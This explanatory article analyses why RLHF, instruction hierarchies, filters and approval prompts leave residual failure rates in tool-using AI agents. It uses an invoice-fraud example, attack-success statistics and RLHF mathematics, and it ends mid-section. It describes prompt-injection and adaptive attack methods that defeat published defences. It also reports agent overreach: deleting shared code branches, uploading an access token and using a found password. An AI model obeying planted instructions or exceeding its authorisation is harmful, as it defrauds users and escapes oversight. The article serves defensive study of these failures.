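# Why RLHF, Instruction Hierarchies and Prompt Filters Leave Residual Failure Rates in Tool-Using AI Agents

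## Tool-using agents and the defences around them

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop, so that the model can request actions, such as sending an email or editing a file, and read the results. Companies connect agents to inboxes, payment systems and code repositories, where an agent can do real damage if it acts on an instruction it should have ignored or misreads one it should have followed. Developers therefore combine several defences. They use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train the model towards outputs that people rate highly. They also train it to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by who wrote them. Prompt filters, which are separate classifiers, flag or block text on its way into or out of the model. Each defence lowers the rate of harmful actions, but none guarantees a rate of zero. The residual failure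 rate is the rate that remains with a stated set of defences switched on.

### The agent loop

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as integers. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes how likely each possible next token is. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the process. The sequence the model reads at each step is its context, which has a maximum length for every model.

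Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out how the loop works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The software puts the standing instructions, the descriptions of the available tools and the user's request into one prompt and converts it to tokens.
2. The model outputs either a message for the user or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives the details it needs.
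3. If the output is a tool call, the software carries it out.
4. The software appends the result to the context and queries the model again.

The loop ends when the model outputs a message instead of a tool call. That can take hundreds of calls.

The model can act on a file or a bank account only by outputting text that a program then executes or rejects, so the developer can add a check at that point that does not depend on the model. The context keeps growing as the agent works. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the entire previous one, so at its thirtieth call the agent still reads a sentence from a web page it fetched at its third, unless the software has condensed the conversation to save space.

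### Where the text comes from

The context holds the model's own earlier messages and tool calls, along with text from four outside sources. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives each source a role. System messages come from the company that made the model, developer messages from the application's builder, and user messages from the person using it. Tool messages hold what programs return, such as search results, files or the text of an email. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) ranks the four in that order, from system down to tool, and classes tool messages as untrusted. By default, OpenAI gives tool output no authority. The model should treat an order in a fetched document as information and act on it only if a higher-ranked message has delegated authority to that document.

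The application assigns these roles, so the sender of an email cannot make it a system message. But the model receives the role in the same sequence of tokens as everything else, and training determines how much weight the model gives it.

Some older technologies had a similar problem and eliminated it. Telephone switches once took their control signals on the same channel as callers' voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate them. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts how AT&T redesigned the switch and a new standard in the 1980s sent commands on a separate channel. Similarly, a programmer can pass a user's input to a database engine in a slot whose contents the engine will never interpret as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), points out that a language model has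 no such slot. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, with no built-in distinction between data and instructions. The NCSC thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix this as completely as programmers fixed it in databases.

### Three kinds of failure

Suppose a company runs an AI office assistant with access to an inbox, a payment tool and a code repository. A clerk asks it to pay this month's invoices. One invoice contains a line from a stranger asking for the money to go to a different bank account.

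If the agent complies with that line, a prompt injection has succeeded and the clerk is the victim. In this attack, a third party places instructions in content the agent reads to make it do something its user did not ask for. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares the attack to phishing, with the model deceived instead of a person.

Early work on such attacks assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) then described indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this attack, an outsider plants instructions in data that an application is likely to retrieve. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines and their own GPT-4 test applications.

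OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective prompt injection attacks now resemble the social engineering that fraudsters use on people. One such email, which outside researchers reported to the company in 2025, worked half the time in testing.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to make the model break its developer's rules. The clerk might try to persuade the assistant to make a payment that the company's instructions forbid. The hostile text arrives in a user message, which ranks above tool output in the instruction hierarchy.

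Overreach is a harmful or unauthorised action that the agent takes with no attacker present. The office assistant might find that it lacks permission for a payment, come across an administrator's password in the code repository, and use it. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of a feature in its coding agent, lists comparable incidents that the company logged among its own staff's agents. One agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. A third was asked to cancel a job and tried to delete the one with the most similar name, though that job could have belonged to someone else.

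Anthropic distinguishes two causes of overreach. An overeager agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect, for example by treating a shared resource as a test copy. Neither involves hostile text, so a filter that searches for planted instructions can't detect them. The action "looks like reasonable problem-solving", in Anthropic's words, and is wrong only because it exceeds what the user authorised.

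UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of lecture slides, says that accidents such as a stale file can also steer an agent. An agent that obeys an out-of-date instruction in such a file behaves just as it would under an injection, but the failure is overreach because nobody attacked the agent.

### Sources and sinks

Security engineers describe an agent's exposure in terms of sources and sinks. A source is a way to influence the agent, and a sink is a capability that does harm in the wrong context. According to OpenAI's analysis, an attacker needs both a way to get text in front of the model and an action worth steering it towards.

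The inbox is the office assistant's most obvious source, since anyone who knows the address can write to it. The repository is another if outsiders can propose changes to the code. The payment tool is a sink, and so is the ability to alter code that the company runs. The inbox is also a sink, because an assistant that can send mail can send the company's documents to a stranger.

Sinks differ in how reversible their damage is. A developer can restore an earlier version of a file from the repository's history, but nobody can take back a password once it has been sent. UT Austin therefore recommends scrutinising outward, irreversible actions and letting agents do reversible work freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. For data theft, the slides adopt a test from the programmer Simon Willison. The theft requires an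 agent that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, so removing any one of these prevents it. Payment fraud doesn't require private data, so the stranger's line in the invoice would work even on an assistant that held no secrets.

Overreach involves a sink, meaning a tool through which the agent can do harm, but no attacker at the source. Keeping untrusted text away from the agent therefore doesn't prevent overreach, whereas a limit on what the payment tool can do applies to every kind of failure.

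### The order of the defences

An action meets the defences roughly in this order, starting with the text that prompts it:

| Layer | What it is for | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Flags or blocks suspicious text before the model reads it | A neural network |
| Trained preferences and instruction hierarchy | Make the model likely to refuse harmful requests and to disregard orders from low-ranked text | A neural network, the agent's own model |
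| Output filter | Checks a reply or tool call before it takes effect | A neural network |
| Permissions and sandbox | Limit the tools, files, accounts and network addresses within the agent's reach | Fixed code |
| Human confirmation | Puts a consequential action before someone who can refuse it | A person |

Products depart from this order. In Claude Code's auto mode, fixed permission rules run before the output filter, which is a classifier. The rules immediately allow tools that cannot change anything, such as text search, and edits to files inside the user's project, which the user can review and reverse later. The classifier checks the remaining actions, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. This saves time and computation, but any action the rules allow never reaches the classifier. Anthropic therefore suspends some of users' own rules, such as blanket permission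 to run any shell command, while auto mode is on.

### One invoice through the layers

The clerk's request arrives first. An input filter scores it and lets it pass because a request to pay invoices looks harmless. Fixed code then assembles the context from the system message, the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the request. The model, a neural network, makes the easy choice to search the inbox and outputs a tool call. The permission rules allow the model to read mail, so the software runs the search and gets five invoices back.

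An input filter scans the tool output before the stranger's line enters the context. OpenAI doubts that such filters can catch a well-made injection, because they would have to recognise a lie, often without the facts that would expose it. The invoice's new bank details, for example, could be genuine, since honest suppliers change theirs too. Filters also differ in how they handle the text they flag. The filter in Claude Code, itself a neural network, leaves the suspicious text in place and adds a warning next to it, which the agent's neural network then processes as more text.

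If the filter misses the line, the outcome depends on the model's training. The instruction hierarchy makes the model likely to ignore orders in tool output. But the clerk did not type in any amounts or account numbers, so the model has to take them from the invoices. It has to accept an account number from an untrusted document as fact, but ignore a sentence in the same document that gives a replacement. This distinction depends on the probabilities the model computes for the next tokens, not on a rule in code, so the model can fail to make it.

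Suppose the agent fails and outputs a payment to the stranger's account. The output filter, another neural network, then examines the call. In Claude Code, this classifier receives only the user's messages and the tool calls. Anthropic removes the tool results so that planted text cannot influence the classifier as well as the agent, and removes the agent's own explanations for a similar reason. Anthropic acknowledges that, as a result, when a call contains a detail the user never gave, the classifier cannot determine where it came from. In the office assistant example, such a filter could confirm that the clerk asked the agent to pay invoices and that the call pays one, but not where the account number came from.

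The next check, if someone has written it, is fixed code. The payment service can compare the account number with a list of approved suppliers and the amount with a cap, and reject the call if either comparison fails. The wording of the invoice doesn't affect the result. OpenAI makes a similar argument using the example of customer service, where a company expects some customers to mislead its employees and uses software to limit the refunds employees can give. The code blocks only what its rules cover, so an inflated invoice from an approved supplier still goes through if it stays under the cap.

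A sandbox alone does not supply such a rule. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox covers only the built-in tool for running commands, and tools from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. An assistant could run its code in a strict sandbox and still have a payment tool with no limits.

If the company never wrote the rule, the software pauses and shows the payment to the clerk, who can refuse it. OpenAI advises users to review the details at this point, but the clerk can judge the payment only by an amount that looks right and a string of digits.

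Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. It also describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among the routine prompts of a coding session. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers were working in a test environment with none of their own code at stake, and a clerk may well take more care over the company's money. Anthropic also had a product change to justify. But neither of these easily explains why the refusal rate fell over a session, and an assistant that asks about every invoice produces the same long run of prompts.

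A classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. In August 2026 Anthropic made it the default approver for new sessions on several of its plans, while still recommending that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. A company that set up its office assistant this way would also leave the final decision to a neural network.

If the clerk approves the payment, the money leaves the account. The payment service returns a receipt, and the software adds it to the context. The model then processes the next invoice with the stranger's line still in that context.

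## What a residual failure rate measures

Suppose the company tests its office assistant with every defence switched on, and the assistant pays the stranger in one test out of a thousand. The assistant's safety could be called probabilistic in two senses, and a developer can eliminate one without affecting the other.

### Random outputs and unknown inputs

Software normally picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities the model computes, so the same invoice can lead to a correct payment one time and a wrong one the next. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a given input produces a given behaviour the input's elicitation probability. They found many inputs with a probability above zero but below 1%, so even a jailbreak that seems to fail can work if someone sends it often enough.

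"Probabilistic" can also describe the limits of what people know. Nobody can tell in advance which invoices have a high elicitation probability, so the developer can only estimate how common such invoices are.

A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. A developer can set it to zero, and the software then always picks the most probable token. The same context then gives the same output, apart from small numerical differences between runs. Suppose that, where the two payments first differ, the model puts 60% on the stranger's account number and 40% on the supplier's. At temperature zero, the assistant pays the stranger every time. A slightly different invoice layout might reverse those probabilities, and the assistant would then never pay the stranger. Each invoice now has an elicitation probability of 0 or 1, but the developer still doesn't know which.

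*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports tests of 13 models from six providers at this setting. The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks in which an attacker has planted instructions. Behaviour still varied substantially across the models, and the researchers had to run the cases to find out what each model would do. Nobody can run every possible case, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different passages of twenty tokens.

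A guarantee covers every input, under stated assumptions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) points out that formal definitions of security usually cover all possible attackers within some limit, such as a limit on computing time. The cap on the office assistant's payment tool is a simpler guarantee, which holds for every invoice provided that every payment goes through the check and the check has no bug. An engineer can confirm this by reading a few lines of code. A model at temperature zero is also deterministic, but that isn't enough to confirm a guarantee, because nobody can read its billions of parameters and work out what it will do with every invoice.

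### Rates and their denominators

Without a guarantee, the developer has to rely on a measured failure rate, which depends on the denominator. Suppose a stranger sends the office assistant ten differently worded invoices in a month and one of them works. The attack success rate per attempt is 10%. If the clerk gave the assistant 200 tasks that month, the failure rate per task is 0.5%. The rate per attacker, allowing ten attempts each, is 100%, because the only attacker got the money. A tester might instead set up four scenarios, each pairing a task with an attacker's goal, succeed in one of them within ten attempts, and report 25%.

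Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model Claude Opus 4.5 reports attack success rates calculated in different ways. In a coding test without extended reasoning, an automated attacker succeeded 0.7% of the time with a single attempt and 17.5% of the time with 200. For its browser extension, Anthropic gave the attacker 100 attempts in each test environment but divided the successes by all the attacks the model encountered. With the newest safeguards on, the result was 1.4%. Because this is a rate per attack and the 17.5% is a rate of success within 200 attempts, comparing them does not show that browsing is safer than coding. Rates do vary across surfaces, and VentureBeat, a technology news site, notes that those Anthropic published for one later model ranged from 0% to 78.6%.

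Many published figures leave out the number of attempts. VentureBeat compared four companies' safety documents in 2026 and found that only Anthropic's showed how the success rate rises as an attacker keeps trying, while OpenAI's gave a single score.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are also independent of each other, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

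1 − (1 − p)^k

A rate of 1% per attempt becomes 87% over two hundred attempts.

Results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, provide a check on this formula. Gray Swan collected attacks from a public arena where thousands of skilled people competed to break leading models. It kept the attacks that worked on several models and measured how often an attacker succeeded within one, ten and a hundred attempts. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* charted the results, and Willison (2025) transcribed the numbers in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. The table compares these numbers with what the formula predicts from the success rate at one attempt. All five models were using extended reasoning.

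| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | Formula for 10 | 100 attempts | Formula for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% | 63.0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 53% | 72.4% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 58% | 85.6% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 74% | 92.0% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 74% | 87.8% | over 99.9% |

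The formula overestimates the success rate every time. The most likely reason is that p is an average over scenarios that differ in difficulty. If every attempt succeeds in one scenario and every attempt fails in another, the average rate per attempt is 50%, and the formula predicts a success rate of 99.9% after ten attempts. The true rate is still 50%, because repeated attempts don't change the outcome in either scenario.

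A milder version of this fits Opus 4.5 well. Suppose that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of succeeding in 63% of scenarios, and that no attempt works in the other 37%. The expected rates are then 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly what Gray Swan measured. For the other four models, the same calculation overestimates the rate at ten attempts by roughly 4 to 11 percentage points, so their scenarios probably vary in more complicated ways.

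The remaining 37% of scenarios may still be vulnerable. If each attempt in that group had a 1 in 5,000 chance of success, a hundred attempts would raise the total by less than one percentage point, but after ten thousand the attacker would have succeeded in 86% of those scenarios. A test that stops at a hundred attempts can't distinguish such scenarios from safe ones. It also can't rule out another explanation, that many of the attacks are similar and so tend to fail together.

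The average matters less to an attacker who can recognise the easy scenarios and direct every attempt at them. Still, lowering the success rate of a single attack helps however many attempts the attacker makes, and that rate is much lower for newer models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports attack success rates against Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen on another benchmark.

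### When a test finds no failures

A test that finds no failures is stronger evidence of a low failure rate when it includes more trials. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n on the true rate, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

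The technology news site The Decoder reported that no attack against Opus 5 succeeded in a browser test of 129 scenarios with Claude's auto mode on. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3% of such scenarios.

When a test is small, the true failure rate could be much higher than the measured one. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning on operating a desktop, the attacker failed in every scenario, even with 200 attempts at each. The other 200-attempt rates in the same results are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests there may have been as few as 14 scenarios. With 14 scenarios, the exact version of the calculation gives an upper bound of 19%. Anthropic concluded that it needed stronger attacks.

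The rule also assumes that the tested inputs are a random sample of the inputs the system will face. If the office assistant processes 3,000 ordinary invoices without a failure, the company can be fairly confident that it mishandles no more than one ordinary invoice in a thousand. But the stranger looks for an invoice that causes a failure, and a bound on how common such invoices are doesn't imply that none exists. At temperature zero, an invoice that works once will work again in the same context.

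The rule is more useful for overreach, where nobody is searching for the failure, but the company still has to test the assistant on the kind of work it will do.

### From a small test to a large deployment

The rule of three counts only failures, so a model that came close to failing many times gets the same bound as one that never came close. Jones and colleagues use these near misses to forecast how bad the worst inputs will be when a model handles far more requests than its developer could test.

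The method first measures the elicitation probability of each test input, either from the model's token probabilities or by sampling many outputs, and then takes the ten inputs with the highest values. When these values are transformed by −log(−log p) and plotted against the logarithm of the number of inputs, they fall roughly on a straight line. Extending that line gives an estimate for the worst input in ten thousand or a hundred thousand.

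The main experiments used Claude models from 2024 and requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. From tests of 100 to 1,000 inputs, Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 inputs. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a company that wants to know whether its payment agent fails once a week or once a quarter, but such a forecast is still more informative than a count of zero failures.

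They also tried the method on behaviour without an attacker. They wrote 100,000 different sets of standing instructions for a model and asked it multiple-choice questions where one option was, for example, to seek more power. Their forecasts of the highest probability of the model choosing such an answer were off by 0.05 on average. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to these questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

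Their paper treats the two meanings of "probabilistic" as separate risks. One measure is the share of inputs that routinely produce the behaviour, meaning those with an elicitation probability above a chosen threshold. Another is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each input once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the formula for repeated attempts, with a separate probability for each input. The chance of at least one failure can be high even if no single input is especially dangerous. If each of a million requests has a 3-in-a-million chance of going wrong, that chance is 95%.

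The method makes the strong assumption that test inputs and deployment inputs come from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adjust their inputs to the model. Their simulated deployments were also at most a thousand times larger than the tests, and far smaller than the billions of requests that large providers handle each day. The forecasts therefore suit accidents and unsophisticated misuse better than attacks by someone who can rewrite the invoice after every failure.

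### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for measuring what such a stranger can achieve, and many later studies use it. It simulates an office workspace with email and a calendar, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each environment has working tools and made-up data, and some of the data contains slots where a stranger could plausibly have written something.

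A test case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. In the bank, for instance, the user may ask the agent to pay a bill while the attacker wants it to transfer money elsewhere. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing each task with every goal in the same environment gave 629 cases. By 2026 there were more than 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

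Ordinary code decides whether an attack succeeded by checking the state of the environment afterwards, such as whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this over a language model as judge because an injection that deceives the agent might deceive the judge as well. They report three numbers:

- the share of user tasks the agent completes with no attack present;
- the share of cases in which it completes the user's task under attack without doing anything the attacker wanted;
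- the share of cases in which the attacker achieves the goal.

The first number guards against a cheap way to score well, since an agent that never does anything is perfectly secure.

The original results are out of date, but they show how much difficulty varies from case to case. OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with the attacker in 92% of cases in the Slack environment. One attacker goal in the travel environment never succeeded, apparently because it required the agent to carry out two unrelated harmful actions and the agent often managed only one. Putting an average over cases like these into the formula for repeated attempts would give a misleading result.

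Debenedetti and colleagues argued against a static test, which uses a fixed set of attacks prepared in advance, because it is easy to build a defence that stops any specific attack and nothing else. They designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. In one experiment, they counted a case as a success if any of four wordings worked, and the attack success rate rose by 10% over the best single wording. But the benchmark also came with ready-made attacks, and researchers with a new defence could run those instead.

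### Static tests and adaptive attackers

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported how 12 published defences performed against attackers who adapted to them. Three of the defences relied on prompts, three on training, four on filters and two on information hidden from the attacker. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

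The team used four families of attack:

- Gradient-based attacks calculate from a model's internal values which changes to a text would bring it closer to the attacker's goal.
- Reinforcement-learning attacks train a second language model to write better attacks.
- Search-based attacks repeatedly rewrite the most promising attempts.
- Human attackers, more than 500 of them, took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

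In all four attack families, the attacker proposes a text, sees how well it did and revises it. The team chose the families it expected to work best against each defence and followed that defence's own test procedure where it could, so the results can't be used to rank the defences. Against most of the 12 defences, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Two of the prompting defences were spotlighting, which marks some of the text with special symbols so that the model can tell trusted text from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The team measured attack success rates as low as 1% with AgentDojo's static attacks and above 95% with the search-based attack. Human participants found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching.

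The headline numbers don't show how results differ between models. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of cases without a defence, 69% with prompt sandwiching and 47% with spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness, but the drop to 47% is hard to reconcile with that. They expect that the search would defeat GPT-5 Mini too with a larger budget, and they note that results vary a great deal between runs. Even so, their data supports the narrower claim that spotlighting made the search less likely to succeed against this model within a fixed budget.

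The training defences expose a model to example attacks so that it learns to resist attacks in general. For one of them, MetaSecAlign, the reported success rate of AgentDojo's static attacks was 2%, but the search-based attack succeeded 96% of the time. Two others, StruQ and Circuit Breakers (which is meant to stop jailbreaks), failed in every case the team tried.

MetaSecAlign is a further-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, so comparing the two shows the effect of the extra training. Against the original model, the search succeeded in every case and typically needed 14 queries. Against MetaSecAlign, it succeeded almost as often but typically needed 37.

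Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of manipulated pictures also failed against new ones. Generating fresh attacks against the current model throughout training helped, but it protected only against the kinds of attack included. The filters the team tested did little better than the other defences.

Anthropic cites these findings in its system card and warns that fixed collections of known attacks can create a false sense of security. Its coding and desktop tests use an automated attacker that adapts.

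### Whether real attackers have these advantages

The study's conditions favoured the attacker. Competition participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls live and then try again. The automated search had up to 800 queries per scenario and received a score after every attempt. A stranger who emails an invoice to the office assistant gets none of this feedback, and the company may block the sender after the second odd invoice. A defence that fails in 96% of cases in the study could therefore fail much less often in an office.

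Nasr and colleagues reply that they were testing whether a defence works, which they treat as a separate question from how hard it is to break. Security researchers conventionally assume that the attacker knows the design and has ample computing power, so that a defence doesn't pass a test only because the attacker was weak. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can legitimately depend on how much computation it takes to break, as encryption does. But breaking encryption would take more computation than anyone has, and they don't think a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors belongs in the same class.

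They add that human attackers succeeded in every case tested, even with limited information and feedback. Attacks also often take few attempts. The search typically needed 14 queries against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with either spotlighting or prompt sandwiching, and a determined stranger could send that many invoices. The stranger could also buy access to the same product and practise on it, seeing the full results.

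Keeping the defence secret also had limited benefit. Against MELON, one of the two defences that depend on hidden information, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked and 95% with it.

The reply is convincing about how much a near-zero score on a static test shows, but it doesn't give a failure rate for an assistant used in an office. That rate depends on how many people attack the assistant and how long they persist. The competition's records give very different rates depending on what is counted. In the prompt-sandwiching challenge, only about 0.2% of the submissions against GPT-5 Mini succeeded, though many of the people submitting were probably inexperienced. The team also compared human attackers with the automated search on 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence. The search succeeded in 69% of them, the best individual who tried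 them all succeeded in 75%, and the participants together broke all 29.

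## RLHF as a learned preference

Developers had trained most of the models in these tests on human preferences before anyone attacked them. That training changes the probability of each output, and its mathematics shows why a harmful output can become very rare without becoming impossible.

### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF starts with a model that can already write fluently and follow instructions. The developer samples two outputs for the same prompt and asks a person which is better. For the office assistant, one output might pay an invoice to a new account, while the other asks the clerk to confirm the change. People find it easier to compare answers than to give them absolute scores, as *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) points out.

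The developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, a second neural network that reads a prompt x and an output y and returns a number, r(x, y). A common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of a preference depends only on the difference between two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

An output has a 50% chance of being preferred if the two rewards are equal, 73% if its reward leads by 1, and 99.3% if it leads by 5. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the person's choice. That loss is 0.31 if the preferred output led by 1 and 1.31 if it trailed by 1. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss, which widens the gap between the rewards for preferred and rejected outputs. The loss would reach zero only if the gap were infinite, so the rewards stay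 finite.

### Why the optimum keeps every output possible

The developer then trains the language model to score well with the reward model without moving too far from where it started. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the standard objective. For a starting model π_ref and a trained model π, the developer maximises the average over prompts of:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of the model's outputs. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over outputs sampled from the trained model. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to outputs and grows as those probabilities diverge. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging. This penalty makes training more stable and discourages reward hacking, where the model learns to produce outputs that the reward model overrates.

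To find the best possible π for one prompt, define a new distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the definition gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Putting this into the objective and collecting terms leaves:

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

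Since log Z(x) does not depend on π and a KL divergence is never negative, the objective is highest when π equals π*. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same solution.

The exponential of a finite number is always above zero, so the optimal model gives some probability to every output that the starting model does, unless the output's reward is minus infinity.

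This result depends on the penalty. If β were zero, the ideal solution would put all the probability on the highest-reward outputs. But training stops after a finite number of updates, and the softmax function, which turns a language model's internal scores into probabilities, gives every token a probability above zero.

The software that picks tokens can make some outputs impossible by discarding the least likely tokens, but it does this one token at a time. A fraudulent payment may differ from a correct one only in the account number, and each digit of the fraudulent number may be quite probable once the model has read an invoice that contains it.

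### A worked example

Suppose the office assistant has two possible outputs, a harmful tool call and a safe alternative. The starting model gives the harmful call a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and the harmful call's reward is 5β lower than the safe alternative's. Training multiplies those odds by exp(−5), or about 0.0067, so the probability of the harmful call falls to about 0.007%, roughly one in 15,000.

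Suppose another context, such as an invoice with a persuasive explanation for its new bank details, raises the starting model's probability of the harmful call to 50%. With the same training and reward gap, the trained model makes the call about 0.7% of the time, which is about a hundred times the failure rate in the first context.

| Starting probability of the harmful call | After training with a gap of 5β |
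|---|---|
| 1% | 0.007% |
| 50% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 87% |

Training divides the odds by about 148 in every row. An attacker can raise the starting odds, and so can an unlucky combination of documents.

The reward also depends on the context, so a good reward model could penalise the payment more heavily when the invoice looks suspicious. Keeping the rate at 0.007% in the 50% context would take a reward gap of 9.6β instead of 5β. Whether training produces a gap that large depends on what the reward model learned about such invoices.

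### Finite data and faulty rewards

Nobody can collect comparisons for every context. More data does help, and *Beyond RLHF* (2025) proves a bound on the trained model's error that halves when the number of comparisons doubles. But the bound applies to the average error over prompts from a fixed distribution, and a model that is badly wrong on one prompt in 10,000 can still have a tiny average error.

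*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) divides the error in RLHF into three parts. Sampling error comes from training on a limited number of prompts and outputs. Reward shift is the gap between the learned reward and the intended one, including the extra error that appears when the model starts producing outputs unlike those the reward model trained on. The third part comes from a shortcut developers usually take when computing the KL penalty. Training on more prompts reduces the sampling error but does not by itself correct a reward model that has misjudged payments.

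In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied what happens when a developer optimises too hard against a faulty reward. They used a large reward model in place of people, trained smaller reward models on its judgments, and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. As the language models moved away from their starting point, scores from the large reward model rose and then fell, even while scores from the smaller ones kept rising. Because of this over-optimisation, a rising reward isn't evidence of safer behaviour, although a fall in overall quality need not mean more harmful tool calls. A developer can limit over-optimisation by using better reward models, stopping training earlier, or penalising movement away from the starting point more heavily.

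Other faults come from the comparisons. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) cites a proof by Hollender and Kraiczy that one simple kind of reward model can give a higher reward to a response that is worse in every respect. It also cites a 2023 survey in which Casper and colleagues treat many reward-model faults as fixable but see a more fundamental limit in people's ability to judge long or highly expert work. A person comparing two agent records of 200 tool calls each could easily miss one wrong account number.

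### Helpfulness against caution

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two reasons why safety training fails. One is competing objectives, where developers reward a model for both helpfulness and safety, but the two goals favor different outputs in some contexts. The clerk wants the invoices paid today, so paying them earns reward for helpfulness even if asking about the account would be safer.

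Safe RLHF, a later method, trains a separate cost model for harmfulness. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), it maximises the helpfulness reward, minus the usual penalty, while keeping the expected cost below a limit. This prevents a developer from unknowingly trading away safety, but the limit applies to the average. If a harmful payment costs 1 and a safe one costs 0, an average limit of 0.001 permits a model that fails every time on one prompt in a thousand. Newer variants replace the average with a high-confidence guarantee or a constraint on the whole distribution of costs, but they still need a cost model that detects the harm.

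A developer could instead make the safety reward much larger. The *Technical Survey* warns that excessive safety tuning makes models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. An assistant trained this way might reject every invoice with new bank details, including those from honest suppliers who have changed banks.

Wei and colleagues called their other explanation mismatched generalisation. A model learns skills from a vast range of text, but its safety training covers a much narrower range, so it may be able to carry out kinds of requests that its safety training never included. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning mostly changes how likely a model is to use abilities it already has, so safety training suppresses harmful abilities without eliminating them. It bases this on studies of reasoning, and extending the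 result to safety is an inference. Safety training can also generalise beyond its examples, so the mismatch explains why gaps are likely but doesn't show where they are.

### Refusals in the opening tokens

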